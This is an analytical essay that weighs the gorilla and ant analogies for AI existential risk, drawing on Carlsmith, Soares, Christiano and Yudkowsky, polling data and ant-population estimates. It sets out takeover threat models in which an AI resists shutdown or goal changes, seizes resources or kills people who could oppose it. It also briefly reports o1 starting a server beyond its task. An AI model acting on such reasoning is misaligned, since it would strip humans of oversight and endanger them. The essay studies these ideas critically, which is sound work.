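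The comparison remains popular. The headline of the Irish Times television review *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026) asks whether AI could do to us what humans did when they "stuck gorillas in zoos". *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla* (Cocke, 2026) starts from Bostrom's sentence and says gorillas would stand no chance if people decided to wipe them out, because people are more intelligent and can coordinate.

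Both Bostrom's sentence and Russell's are about dependence, in which a stronger party's choices determine whether a weaker party survives, whether or not the stronger party ever does harm. Gorillas in a well-guarded reserve may be growing in number, but they rely on rangers to keep poachers out, a government to keep farmers off the land, and often tourists to help pay for it. The gorillas could do nothing if these people stopped, so they are as dependent as gorillas whose forest is about to become farmland. The two groups will fare very differently only because the people they depend on want different things.

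Dependence also explains why these writers chose gorillas. An ant colony in a valley that engineers plan to flood depends on the engineers' decision, but ants in general don't depend on people in this way, because people couldn't wipe them all out even if they decided to. Gorillas are few, large and slow to breed, so their survival as a species does depend on what people decide.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has a similar idea of domination, in which a slave with a kindly master is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time and answer to nobody for it. His remedy is to make power accountable, for instance through courts. Gorillas have no such remedy, because only people can enforce or repeal the laws that protect them. If people had no way to hold a superintelligence accountable, they would be safe only as long as it chose to treat them well. Some people would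 gladly accept that, but others would consider it a serious loss even if nothing bad ever followed.

Russell himself does not infer harm from dependence. Fortson suggested to him that a vastly superior machine was unlikely to keep working for people, since people would be in the gorillas' position. Russell would not assume that machines will act as humans have acted towards other species. His gorilla problem therefore concerns who would hold power. How a machine would use that power is a separate question, and the history of gorillas is poor evidence about it because it shows only what humans did.

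### Clever people or clever societies?

The obvious alternative to AI Impacts' first step is that culture, the knowledge and tools people have built up over centuries, put humans in charge. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) notes that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The timing of human dominance also favours the cultural explanation. People with brains much like ours have existed for a few hundred thousand years, but for most of that time they were few and had little effect on the fate of gorillas. The tools, farms and states that changed this came late, without any comparable change in the brain.

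Culture and intelligence are not fully separate explanations, since people presumably needed better minds than a gorilla's to build up so much culture. But if humans have power over gorillas mostly because of accumulated culture, a single brilliant machine would be more like a brilliant person alone in a forest, and would not have the same power over humans.

Defenders reply that AI systems can have everything that culture gave to people. Carlsmith points out that software is far easier to duplicate and edit than brains, and that information moves more easily between artificial systems. Non-human agents can also form groups and use technology, and he thinks doing so better than humans is one of the main things that would make advanced AI formidable. Ngo likewise expects copying and cultural learning among many AIs to matter a great deal in the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence.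 Today's language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so unlike gorillas, they can start with much of what took people thousands of years to write down.

This is a good reply, but it gives AI only the part of culture that consists of information. Much of the rest consists of power stations, ports, armies, property and the habits of people who do as their institutions expect. An AI could know how a power station works without controlling one. Gorillas had no organised civilisation to defend when humans began to outdo them, whereas an AI would start out in a world that people already run. AIs could still acquire these other parts of culture by persuasion, theft or purchase, or because people handed them over. The second species argument is incomplete without an account of how that would happen.

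Corporations are already more capable than any individual in some ways, especially in work that many people can do in parallel, yet humanity has not lost control of its future to them. Carlsmith answers that corporations consist of people, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them in important ways. A corporation without people would have neither restraint. He still thinks the simple warning about intelligent agents might be misleading about the roles of groups, technology and trade in human dominance, and that a full version of the argument would have to say more about them.

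*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that general intelligence may undermine the species that has it, because the ability to change an environment grows faster than the ability to foresee the results. On the stronger version of this thesis, even a well-aligned superintelligence could create existential risks. If that is right, a dominant species may not last, but its end would not help the species it dominates. Gorillas have no say in whether humans fight a nuclear war, yet a war that ended human civilisation might well kill them too.

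### Elephants, beetles and Hawking's cat

AI Impacts questions whether greater intelligence generally brings dominance, since elephants are much more intelligent than beetles and yet have not clearly dominated them. Carlsmith similarly points out that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but have never had any say in whether mice survive. Organisms can also cause devastation without intelligence. Plants changed the atmosphere as they spread and diversified in the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, and scientists think those changes helped cause a mass extinction.

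So there is no general law that the cleverer species rules. A defender of the argument can reply that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold. An elephant's intelligence helps it find water and keep track of its relatives, but the elephant can't use it to clear a landscape of beetles and has no reason to. Humans can plan over years and build tools that make other tools, so more intelligence gives them more control over everything else. The Devonian plants did damage without intelligence, but that is consistent with the claim that enough intelligence leads to dominance.

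The threshold reply is plausible, but it weakens the argument somewhat. Only one species has crossed the threshold, so the history of life on Earth gives us one case in which great intelligence led to dominance. We can't tell from that case which of the many things peculiar to humans was responsible, or how often dominance would follow if other species crossed the threshold.

It also matters which abilities an AI has. AI Impacts points out that a calculator is better at sums than any human but doesn't dominate anyone. Carlsmith avoids this objection by limiting his argument to systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. He also requires that they make plans and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. This makes the second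 step of AI Impacts' list much harder to deny, but it turns the third into a substantial forecast about the kind of AI people will build.

Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer and critic of these arguments, used Stephen Hawking's cat as a counterexample in a 2016 talk, arguing that intelligence needs some means of acting. Hawking was one of the cleverest people alive, but he could not have got his cat into its carrier if it did not want to go. Ceglowski expected listeners to object that Hawking was disabled, and he answered that an AI on a server would also have no body and would have to talk people into doing things for it. He added that the cat would have hurt even Einstein, who could have used his hands.

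The example counts against the claim that a cleverer party can always get its way at a given moment, but it doesn't show that the weaker party is independent. Hawking could have asked someone to put the cat in the carrier, and people get unwilling cats to the vet every day. An animal can also depend on people who don't control everything it does. Even a cat that never went into the carrier would depend on the household for its food, and on its owners' decisions about whether it goes outdoors or has kittens.

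The risk of depending on a stronger party is easy to see with physical strength. When Smith's pet rabbit accidentally bit him, he needed only a plaster on one finger, but he remarks that a tiger would have killed him. People mostly keep pets they could restrain if necessary. Smith says nobody has had to apply that principle to intelligence until now, and he concludes that humanity's destiny is "(mostly) out of our hands". He reaches that conclusion too quickly, because intelligence, unlike a tiger's strength, becomes power only through access to tools, money or willing people.

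People could deny it that access, or switch the machine off. In a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had never flicked the off switch to humanity, though they certainly had reasons. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be much better at it. This argument is more convincing for an AI that already runs on many machines than for one that people can still isolate. People are also discussing the off switch before the machine exists, whereas chimpanzees had no idea that humans would become a threat.

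### What conquest and colonial rule show

Human societies have often met far stronger ones. AI Impacts lists as a counterargument that powerful countries today arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually gained independence. If this is the usual pattern, dependence may be survivable and temporary.

The record of colonisation is worse than a count of independent countries suggests. In Tasmania, British settlers and the diseases they brought reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand to a few hundred within about thirty years of the first settlement in 1803, though descendants of the survivors live there today. Most of the Taíno of the Caribbean died within a few decades of the Spanish arrival. Counting countries also doesn't show who became independent. In the United States, Argentina and Australia, the new states belonged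 largely to settlers and their descendants, and the peoples they had displaced stayed under foreign rule. India, Ghana and Indonesia are better examples for the optimist, because the colonised population took over the state.

Colonised peoples in places like India had several advantages that gorillas did not. British rule relied on Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, and it became hard to sustain once many of them refused to cooperate. Indians could also learn whatever the British knew about law, weapons and party politics, because the gap between the two societies was not one of intelligence. Some British voters sympathised with them, and the Second World War left Britain too poor to hold on. India's independence is encouraging only to the extent that people would have similar advantages with AI, which depends on whether the AI needs human labour, whether humans can catch up, and whether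 anything on the AI's side gives weight to human interests.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that many of those who fear superintelligence think activating one before solving alignment would be irreversible, because nobody could afterwards take back control or change the AI's goals. They reason that any change to an agent's goals would be a disaster by the standards of its current goals, since its future self would work against them, so the agent has a strong reason to prevent the change. But empires also had strong reasons to keep their colonies, and most of them failed. The prediction of permanence therefore depends on the AI being so far ahead that no resistance could succeed, and how far ahead it would be is still an unanswered question.

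Conquerors have not needed to be more intelligent than the people they conquered. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred Spaniards, and by 1521 he had taken the Aztec capital with the help of tens of thousands of Indigenous allies and a smallpox epidemic. His conquest is evidence against the narrow claim that dominance comes from superior minds, but it also gives optimists a reason to worry, because it suggests that one party can make another dependent on it with a much smaller advantage than humans have over ants. A moderate lead in technology and organisation might be enough, especially if the weaker side is divided. Cortés's allies had their own quarrels with the Aztecs, and some people might similarly side with an AI that offered to help them against their rivals.

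### Carlsmith's verdict, and the premises that go missing

Carlsmith considers the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Besides the mice and the role of culture, he notes that human control over other species still has limits. He gives most weight to the objection that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will be able to control many aspects of how they build and empower AI. Whether this control will be good enough, he adds, is a further question.

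Carlsmith uses the argument again in a 2024 essay, reducing it to a single premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth and more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary". He says again that the logic is very far from airtight, but he likes it as an intuition pump, an example that makes an idea easy to feel. He often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. To estimate the danger, he used a separate argument with six premises about incentives, the difficulty of alignment and how AI systems might seek power. From that argument he estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

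Ngo borrows an example from Russell to show why a shaky argument can still deserve attention. Suppose a message from space announced that aliens would land on Earth in the next century. People might doubt that the message was genuine, or that the aliens would be hostile, but it would still be sensible to prepare. Ngo warns against applying this reasoning to tiny probabilities. He thinks that if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1%, the arguments would probably contain some basic confusion that people should sort out first.

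One complaint about the gorilla comparison is that interview guests use it before anyone has said what intelligence means. The guest asks listeners to consider what humans can do to animals, and then to imagine being the animal. Listeners get a vivid picture of helplessness, but they don't learn which of the machine's abilities would make them helpless, or how being good at those tasks would give it power over people who resist. The guest moves from a system that is better at some tasks to one that is smarter in general, and then to one that pursues a future of its own choosing, without arguing for either step. The complaint is fair when applied to this short version, but much weaker against Carlsmith or Ngo, who state these steps as premises and say how much they doubt them.

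People often leave premises out in conversation, however. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which often features AI researchers and executives. Of the 1,943 conclusions they collected, 76% rested on at least one unstated premise. Speakers stated more than 90% of their factual claims outright but left about a third of their causal claims implicit. "More capable, therefore in control" is a causal claim of this kind. The pessimists were no worse than others at giving reasons, and their conclusions rested on slightly more premises than the optimists' did. The models had to infer the unstated premises, so the percentages depend on how they reconstructed each argument. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

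The same study found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about current facts. More information about gorillas would therefore be unlikely to settle their disagreement, since both sides already accept that gorillas depend on people.

### Does the argument persuade people?

AI Impacts tried to find out in 2024 with a casual poll of the American public. About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a new estimate. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

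The second species argument ranked in the middle. Arguments about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people misusing new power or events moving too fast, raised people's estimates more than arguments about dangerous new agents, including the second species argument. An appeal to expert opinion raised them least. In the first round, the pollsters had printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. A reader's reaction to the second species argument may therefore depend heavily on whether it appears with the counterarguments about elephants and beetles.

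The poll also included a control, an argument that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. The pollsters presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, though it contained no reason to think so. It ranked third from the bottom at raising people's estimates but third from the top for being compelling. Every argument, including this one, scored between 2 and 3 on average. People may have rated how well each passage supported its own claim, which the music passage did well, or they may not have read very closely. Either way, we can learn almost nothing from the compellingness ratings about how well the second species argument works.

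The changes in the estimates are not much better. If the pollsters divided the main round evenly, only about 45 people read each argument, too few to rank arguments with such small effects. People also changed their answers much more often when they used a slider than when they typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice. One participant rated an argument's compellingness 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. The pollsters called the poll small and scrappy and said they had done little error checking.

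Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, ran a comparable test on 111 AI experts, mostly academics. He randomly assigned each expert one of four readings. Three were warnings, by Russell, by the computer scientist Bill Joy and by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing.

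None of the readings was included to test the second species argument, so the result is only indirect evidence about it. About one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and 87 of the 111 respondents continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With so few people, the survey could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that a few pages of argument rarely change an expert's mind immediately, whichever argument they contain.

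Field found that the experts' beliefs tended to cluster into two outlooks, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. People with the second outlook thought of future AIs as more like species than tools. Of all the experts, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 35% agreed that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly. For these experts, the second species argument fails at the premise that AI is a species, before the comparison with gorillas. Anyone trying to persuade them would have to support that premise with evidence about how AI systems behave.

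## Indifference, and three ways it can kill

The gorillas depend on people, but that doesn't determine how people will treat them. The same would be true of humans who depended on an AI. The ant comparison adds the claim that an AI could be indifferent to whether people live.

### Indifference, malice, concern and ignorance

Someone is indifferent to others if she gives their survival no weight of its own, for or against. An engineer who knows there is an anthill in the valley, and ignores it as she would a pebble, is indifferent to ants. People who aren't indifferent can also kill the colony. A child who burns ants with a magnifying glass for fun is malicious, because he counts their deaths as a gain. Someone who steps over ants on the pavement, like the people in Harris's talk, has slight concern for them, but might still build a house on their nest. A walker who treads on a nest hidden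 under leaves is ignorant of it, and might have gone round it if she had known.

Suppose a road could take either of two routes at the same cost, and only one goes through an ants' nest. An indifferent planner would have no reason to prefer either route. A planner with slight concern for the ants would spare the nest, and a malicious one would destroy it. But if sparing the nest cost a lot, both the indifferent planner and the slightly concerned one would destroy it. So we can't tell from Hawking's flooded anthill whether his builders are indifferent or slightly concerned.

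Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reports that nearly all careful writers on superintelligence dismiss the malevolent robots of films and worry instead about indifference. He points out that people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and that hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without meaning to. He also calls a well-meaning AI "indifferent" when it doesn't know what people value and so concludes that they would be best off on hallucinogenic drugs. That AI is better described as ignorant. The difference matters because more information might correct an ignorant AI, whereas an indifferent one could understand human values perfectly and still not act on them.

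Eden adds that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent the stronger party may be. His own example counts against this, because people treat pigs far worse than dogs, even though dogs are probably no cleverer than pigs.

### Indifference can save or destroy

The statement "our survival depends on the AI's indifference" is ambiguous, because indifference could protect us or kill us. An indifferent party leaves others alone wherever its needs don't overlap with theirs. People don't bother an ant colony on a mountainside they have no use for, and Wells's artilleryman hoped to survive in the London drains for the same reason. But if their needs do overlap, an indifferent party will destroy the others for even a small gain, because it gives their survival no weight. We therefore can't tell whether an AI's indifference would be dangerous until we know what the AI would need.

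The overlap can also grow without any change in attitude. People who lived in Hawking's valley 5,000 years ago presumably cared no more about the anthill than the engineers do, but they couldn't flood it. Similarly, an AI that ignored people's welfare might do little harm while it ran on a few servers and a great deal once it controlled the world's power stations.

### Side effects, resources and threats

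An indifferent party can kill as a side effect of doing something else. Hawking's builders gain nothing from the ants' deaths, and they would still have filled the reservoir if the colony had moved out a week earlier.

This could happen to people through heat. Suppose machines spread until their waste heat equalled a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. They would be using about 600 times as much energy as humanity does now, a little over nine doublings. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the Earth would have to warm by about 2.4%, or roughly 6°C, to shed the extra heat. If the waste heat equalled all the absorbed sunlight, the warming would be nearly 50°C. Both figures leave out any further changes in the climate. People could not survive the second case, though machines designed for it might.

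A stronger party can also kill by taking what the weaker one lives on or is made of. Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms describes this danger, and hunters drove the sea mink to extinction this way, for its fur. The anthill is only a partial example, since the builders want the land under the ants but have no use for the ants. Taken literally, the sentence about atoms is weak, because people make up only about a ten-thousandth of the living matter on Earth. The land, water and sunlight people need would be worth much more to an AI than their bodies.

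Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, combined these two dangers in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He said that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

Finally, a stronger party may kill to remove a threat. The ant comparison hardly illustrates this, because people poison ants that get into their kitchens but don't worry that ants will build a rival to humanity. People could build a rival AI, or try to switch off the first one. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* argues that a far more capable system would have a reason to destroy humanity if people opposed its goals, even if it didn't hate them. Being more capable than ants puts people in more danger here, because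 an AI has more reason to disarm or kill people who could interfere with it, unless they can defend themselves so well that attacking them isn't worth the risk.

Harm that an AI causes as a side effect can also lead to deliberate harm. Unlike ants threatened by a dam, people would try to stop an AI that was overheating the planet, which would give it a reason to act against them. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* argues that a system that aims for the wrong state of the world is much more dangerous than one that only does accidental damage. Engineers can repair a factory that leaks poison by accident, but if the leak served a system's aim, the system would try to prevent the repair.

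### Why an AI might need what we need

An AI might seek more land and energy than people give it. The usual reason to expect this is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. Whether a machine's goal is to cure a disease or to make paperclips, it will probably do better if it stays switched on, keeps its goal and acquires more energy and computing power. Hawking took this argument from Omohundro. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the example of an AI that aims to move a ball up a hill. People who get in its way are obstacles, as a wall would be. Attempts to shut it down or change its goal are obstacles too, because they would make the ball less likely to reach the top. MIRI expects any AI that is good at long, difficult tasks to keep finding ways around obstacles, since such tasks can't be done otherwise. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary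 of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, describes an early sign of this in OpenAI's o1. Its task was to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems, but the programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers. o1 found an open port and started the server itself.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested instrumental convergence by using decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. He found that it would tend to preserve those desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open for later, but he found no general tendency towards the other steps on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that these tendencies give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. Eden had already noted that Omohundro's argument covers only certain kinds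 of AI in certain circumstances, such as self-improving systems in a free market.

Defenders can fairly reply that companies don't choose goals at random. They train AI systems for long, profitable tasks, and resources help with most of those. But this reply replaces a general result about rational agents with a forecast about particular products. The same training might also teach those products to limit what they take.

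### Soares's argument, step by step

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, is the fullest short version of the argument from indifference. Soares assumes that an AI is completely indifferent to people and asks why it would then kill them. Many readers replied, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thought the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people was about 50% rather than 99%.

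Soares first considers an AI that burns living things for energy. He recalls, though he hasn't checked the figure in years, that burning the living matter on a square metre of ground yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. An AI could use that energy to think faster or launch its space probes sooner, and so get to galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise put out of reach. But by that figure, burning the whole biosphere would give the AI a one-time gain of only about ten days' sunlight. Christiano calls this a rounding error compared with the delay from keeping the Earth habitable, which he guesses would be closer to a month than a year.

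Soares argues that the AI could mine both the asteroids and the Earth, in response to the suggestion that it would mine asteroids and leave the Earth alone. An indifferent AI would consider only whether the biosphere holds more energy than it takes to collect, even if the Sun holds more. It might also enclose the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth. One reader doubted that there was enough material within reach to build one. Another replied that Mercury, Venus and Mars would supply enough, and that the AI could freeze the Earth by blocking only the small fraction of sunlight that reaches it. Christiano thinks that pollution from very rapid industrial growth is a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere.

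Christiano's main objection is that the AI would gain very little by killing humanity. He guesses that doing so would increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, so even a very slight preference for people to live, or to die, would matter more than the resources.

This objection doesn't refute what Soares set out to show, as he pointed out repeatedly in the discussion. If an AI gives human survival no weight at all, it will kill people for a trillionth of its resources. But if Christiano's figures are roughly right, someone who expects extinction for this reason can't just show that an AI would care very little about people. They have to show that it would value human survival less than that tiny gain, which is hard to be sure of for a mind nobody has built.

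Soares then argues that people would pose a threat to the AI because, having just built one superintelligence, they could build another. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill people than to secure everything it builds against a rival, or to monitor billions of people who are trying to evade it.

Readers suggested several easier solutions. One argued that assigning several superintelligent guards to every human would take little energy compared with keeping that human alive. Another said the AI could destroy technology instead of people, because eight billion people without it could not build a rival any time soon. That reader admitted most people might die anyway without global supply chains. A third thought a superintelligence should worry less about what people might build than about the successors it would build itself.

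These replies are convincing for an AI that is already secure, but much less so for one that has only just begun to take over and might not yet have guards to spare. Christiano thinks a weak AI might carry out deadly threats to make people back down, or find that it can't be sure of its safety without killing them.

Soares also says in the post that cows survive because people can't yet turn their atoms into anything more useful, and that the remaining horses survive mainly because some people like them. The first example relates to trade and the second to concern.

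One reader objected that Soares writes about "the AI" as if there would be only one. Another replied that several AIs could agree to divide up the Earth and leave people out of the negotiations. The colonial powers often fought one another, but this did little to help the people whose land they were taking.

### The argument of the 2025 book

The post assumes that the AI is indifferent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for that assumption in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In outline, the book's argument is:

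1. Companies grow AIs through training, without choosing or understanding in detail what those AIs will want.
2. A superintelligence produced in this way will therefore have strange goals, and human welfare will almost certainly not be one of them.
3. For almost any such goal, living people are not the most efficient means, so the AI will have no reason to keep them.
4. It will use the Earth for its own purposes instead of leaving people alone.
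5. People will be unable to stop it.

Few people in the field dispute that engineers can't read an AI's goals from the billions of numbers that training produces. The dispute about step 1 is over how much control engineers still have. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) points out that engineers can pause training, test the system and make changes, which nobody could do during evolution, the authors' main analogy.

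For step 2, the authors also appeal to the number of possible goals. MIRI says that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that a bad goal is likely. Most ways to arrange a lorryload of bricks are useless heaps, yet bricklayers usually produce walls. The argument therefore depends on how well training can steer an AI towards the intended goals. The authors think current methods steer very badly, but counting possible goals doesn't show this.

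Step 3 is the claim that an AI would not find people useful. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the book's website, says that a person and a chess program working together play better than the person alone but worse than the program alone. Another page, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, says that an AI would find better sources than people for whatever it valued. It is responding to the hope that an AI would keep people because they make art, and to a plan by Musk's company xAI to build an AI that values truth and curiosity. *Book review*, which agrees with the book except that it would add "probably" before "dies", says that an AI that enjoyed having people around as pets could design something it enjoyed more.

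This argument assumes that an AI would replace anything less than ideal. People often keep an old dog or a shabby garden without asking whether something else would give them more pleasure. An AI with one unlimited goal might replace people, but one with several modest goals might be satisfied long before it had to. One possible reply is that more resources make success slightly more certain even for a modest goal, so an indifferent AI would still have a reason to take them. Whether it would keep taking them for smaller and smaller improvements depends on how its makers trained it.

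Step 4 relies largely on the arguments in the 2023 post. *Book review* adds that keeping people alive would limit how much energy the AI could generate, because it would have to avoid overheating the Earth.

Kraus disputes step 5, arguing that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's story, an AI called Sable can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, but its makers never test it properly. Sable steals a copy of itself and starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI. Kraus finds this implausible and notes that tighter security at AI companies and biological laboratories would make every stage harder. Other AIs might also oppose Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those AIs on humanity's side either.

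As with Ngo's premises, all five steps have to hold. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively, and someone who is 90% sure of the conclusion must be about 98% sure of each step on average, given the ones before it. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, which would require about 99.9% for each step. Step 4 does have several independent supports, as Soares would say, because the AI's need for energy and its fear of a rival could each be enough, but they don't make the other steps more likely.

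### The sparing condition

The disagreement between Soares and Christiano depends on four quantities, which we can put in a single inequality. A stronger party that is able to destroy a weaker one spares it if

concern + gains from trade > cost of sparing + threat.

We can call this the sparing condition. It is only a way of keeping track of the arguments, and does not come from the literature. Concern is what the stronger party would give up purely to keep the weaker one alive. Gains from trade are what the stronger party can get from the weaker one only while the weaker one lives. The cost of sparing is what the stronger party loses by working around the weaker one, minus what it would use up in killing them. The threat is the harm the stronger party expects if the weaker one survives, or what it would give up to guard against that harm, if that is less.

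Suppose a builder would pay up to £1 to avoid destroying an anthill, but moving the foundations would cost £2,000. The ants have nothing to offer and pose no threat, so the builder has no other reason to spare them and destroys the anthill. If the nest were at the edge of the site and avoiding it cost only 50p, the builder would spare it.

For humans and a superintelligence, no one has measured any of the terms, and there are only rough guesses about how much the AI would give up by sparing us. Besides Christiano's estimate, Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI would give up about 0.45 billionths of its income by leaving the Earth its sunlight.

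| Term | Anthill on a building site | Humans facing a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Very small | Unknown; Soares expects none of the kind that would save people, while Christiano thinks a little is plausible |
| Gains from trade | None | Unknown |
| Cost of sparing | High if the nest is under the foundations, low if it is at the edge | Unknown; probably a tiny share of the AI's eventual resources, but perhaps much more during a conflict |
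| Threat | Almost none | Unknown; probably highest while people can still build a rival or switch the AI off |

Soares's post describes the case in which both terms on the left are zero. The AI then destroys humanity if the right side is at all above zero. Christiano replies that the right side is probably so small that almost any concern would save people. Both positions are consistent with the condition and differ mainly over whether the concern would be zero.

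Competition between AIs can sharply increase how much an AI loses by sparing humanity. Suppose that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI by a month and make it lose a billionth of everything it could ever obtain. If it were racing a rival for the same resources, the same delay might make it lose 1% of the total, ten million times as much. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. With several AIs, the condition also has to hold for each one that could destroy humanity, unless another AI protects people from it.

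The threat people pose to an AI would probably fall over time. They would be most dangerous while they still ran the chip factories and power stations it needed, so an AI that could easily spare them after a century might still kill them in its first year.

The condition assumes that the stronger party knows what its actions will do and weighs the results. An ignorant AI could kill people it would have preferred to spare. An AI might follow a rule instead of weighing results, just as many people would refuse to kill a stranger whatever they stood to gain. One reader of Soares's post suggested that AIs trained on human culture might respect the boundaries of any beings already present, without caring about humans in particular. A firm rule of that kind would count as a very large amount of concern in the inequality. The condition also covers only survival, so an AI that kept humanity in a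 zoo would satisfy it.

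## What people have done to ants

Critics of the ant comparison often point out that people haven't killed all the ants, or even tried to. People kill the ants that get in their way and ignore the rest, so an AI that treated people the same way might leave most of them alone.

The speakers who use the comparison describe the loss of a nest and then warn about the loss of humanity, while these critics reply that ants in general have survived. The scale of the loss varies greatly, since a builder who digs up a nest destroys one colony, but a farmer who clears the only forest where a species lives destroys the species. To destroy all ants, people would have to wipe out thousands of species on every continent except Antarctica.

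### Twenty quadrillion ants

*The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss et al., 2022) estimated that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any moment, or 2 followed by 16 zeros. Earlier figures were mostly guesswork. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) traced the first published one to a children's book. Several later ones were calculated by assuming that ants made up a fixed share of the world's insects, using a rough insect total extrapolated from south-east England.

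Schultheiss and colleagues gathered 465 studies that had counted ants on the ground, covering 1,306 places. Many used pitfall traps, which catch more ants when the ants are more active and so can't show how many live on a square metre. To estimate the number of ants on the ground, the team used only studies that had collected leaf litter from a measured area and counted the ants in it. They worked out an average density for each biome (a large region with similar climate and vegetation, such as tropical savanna), multiplied it by the biome's area and added up the results. This gave about 3 quadrillion ants. They estimated a little over 1 quadrillion more in trees from another 24 studies, in which researchers had blown insecticide into the trees and collected what fell.

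Both methods mostly catch ants that have left the nest to look for food. The team estimated that these foragers make up 22% of a colony, so they multiplied the sum by 100/22 and got 19.8 quadrillion ants.

The team gives a standard error of 5 quadrillion, but this reflects only the variation between samples. Nobody collected nearly four-fifths of the ants in the total, and their number depends on the figure of 22% for the share of a colony that forages. If the share were 30%, the total would be about 14.5 quadrillion. The team still considers its estimate conservative, because it leaves out ants that live underground and those in northern conifer forests. Fayle and Klimes agree that it is probably too low, citing a survey of both soil and litter that found about 1,000 ants per square metre in tropical forests, where the litter samples had 28 to 58. But they add that it might be too high,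 because ecologists probably prefer to sample undisturbed land and people have altered 55% of ice-free land.

On these figures there are about 2.5 million ants for every person, with a combined dry weight of about 3 kg. The world's ants contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, more than wild birds and mammals combined but only a fifth as much as humanity, so the popular claim that ants weigh as much as people is probably wrong. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) gives a separate estimate, which implies about 10 million tonnes of carbon for ants in the soil. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same ants, but their agreement is encouraging.

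We can use these densities to estimate the harm from Hawking's dam. Suppose its reservoir floods ten square kilometres of tropical forest, with about 100 foraging ants per square metre across the litter and trees. If there are 4.5 ants in the colony for every forager, the water drowns about 4.5 billion ants. That is less than one in four million of the world's ants. The same share of humanity would be about 2,000 people.

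Builders have destroyed countless ant nests, usually without noticing, though some countries protect the nests of certain species by law. These losses have had no visible effect on the survival of ants as a whole. An AI that treated people the way builders treat ants would destroy a village, and an AI with many projects might do so many times. That would be terrible, but it would be far from human extinction.

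### Three thousand years in Fiji

A single count can't show whether ants are becoming rarer, and almost nobody monitored insect populations until recently. In *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna*, Liu, Sarnat and colleagues (2025) instead reconstructed the history of Fiji's ants from their DNA.

Researchers studying Fiji's ants sequenced DNA from more than 4,000 museum specimens. Krywko (2025) explains in *Fiji's ants might be the canary in the coal mine* how this can reveal past populations. A population whose members are genetically very alike probably descends from a small number of recent ancestors, while a diverse population has probably been stable for a long time. The traps had left the DNA badly broken up, so the team compared short fragments from the same places in each ant's genome. They then simulated thousands of years of ant populations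 under various conditions and picked the histories that best matched the diversity of the real ants. The method shows whether a breeding population grew or shrank, but it can't give the number of ants in a particular year.

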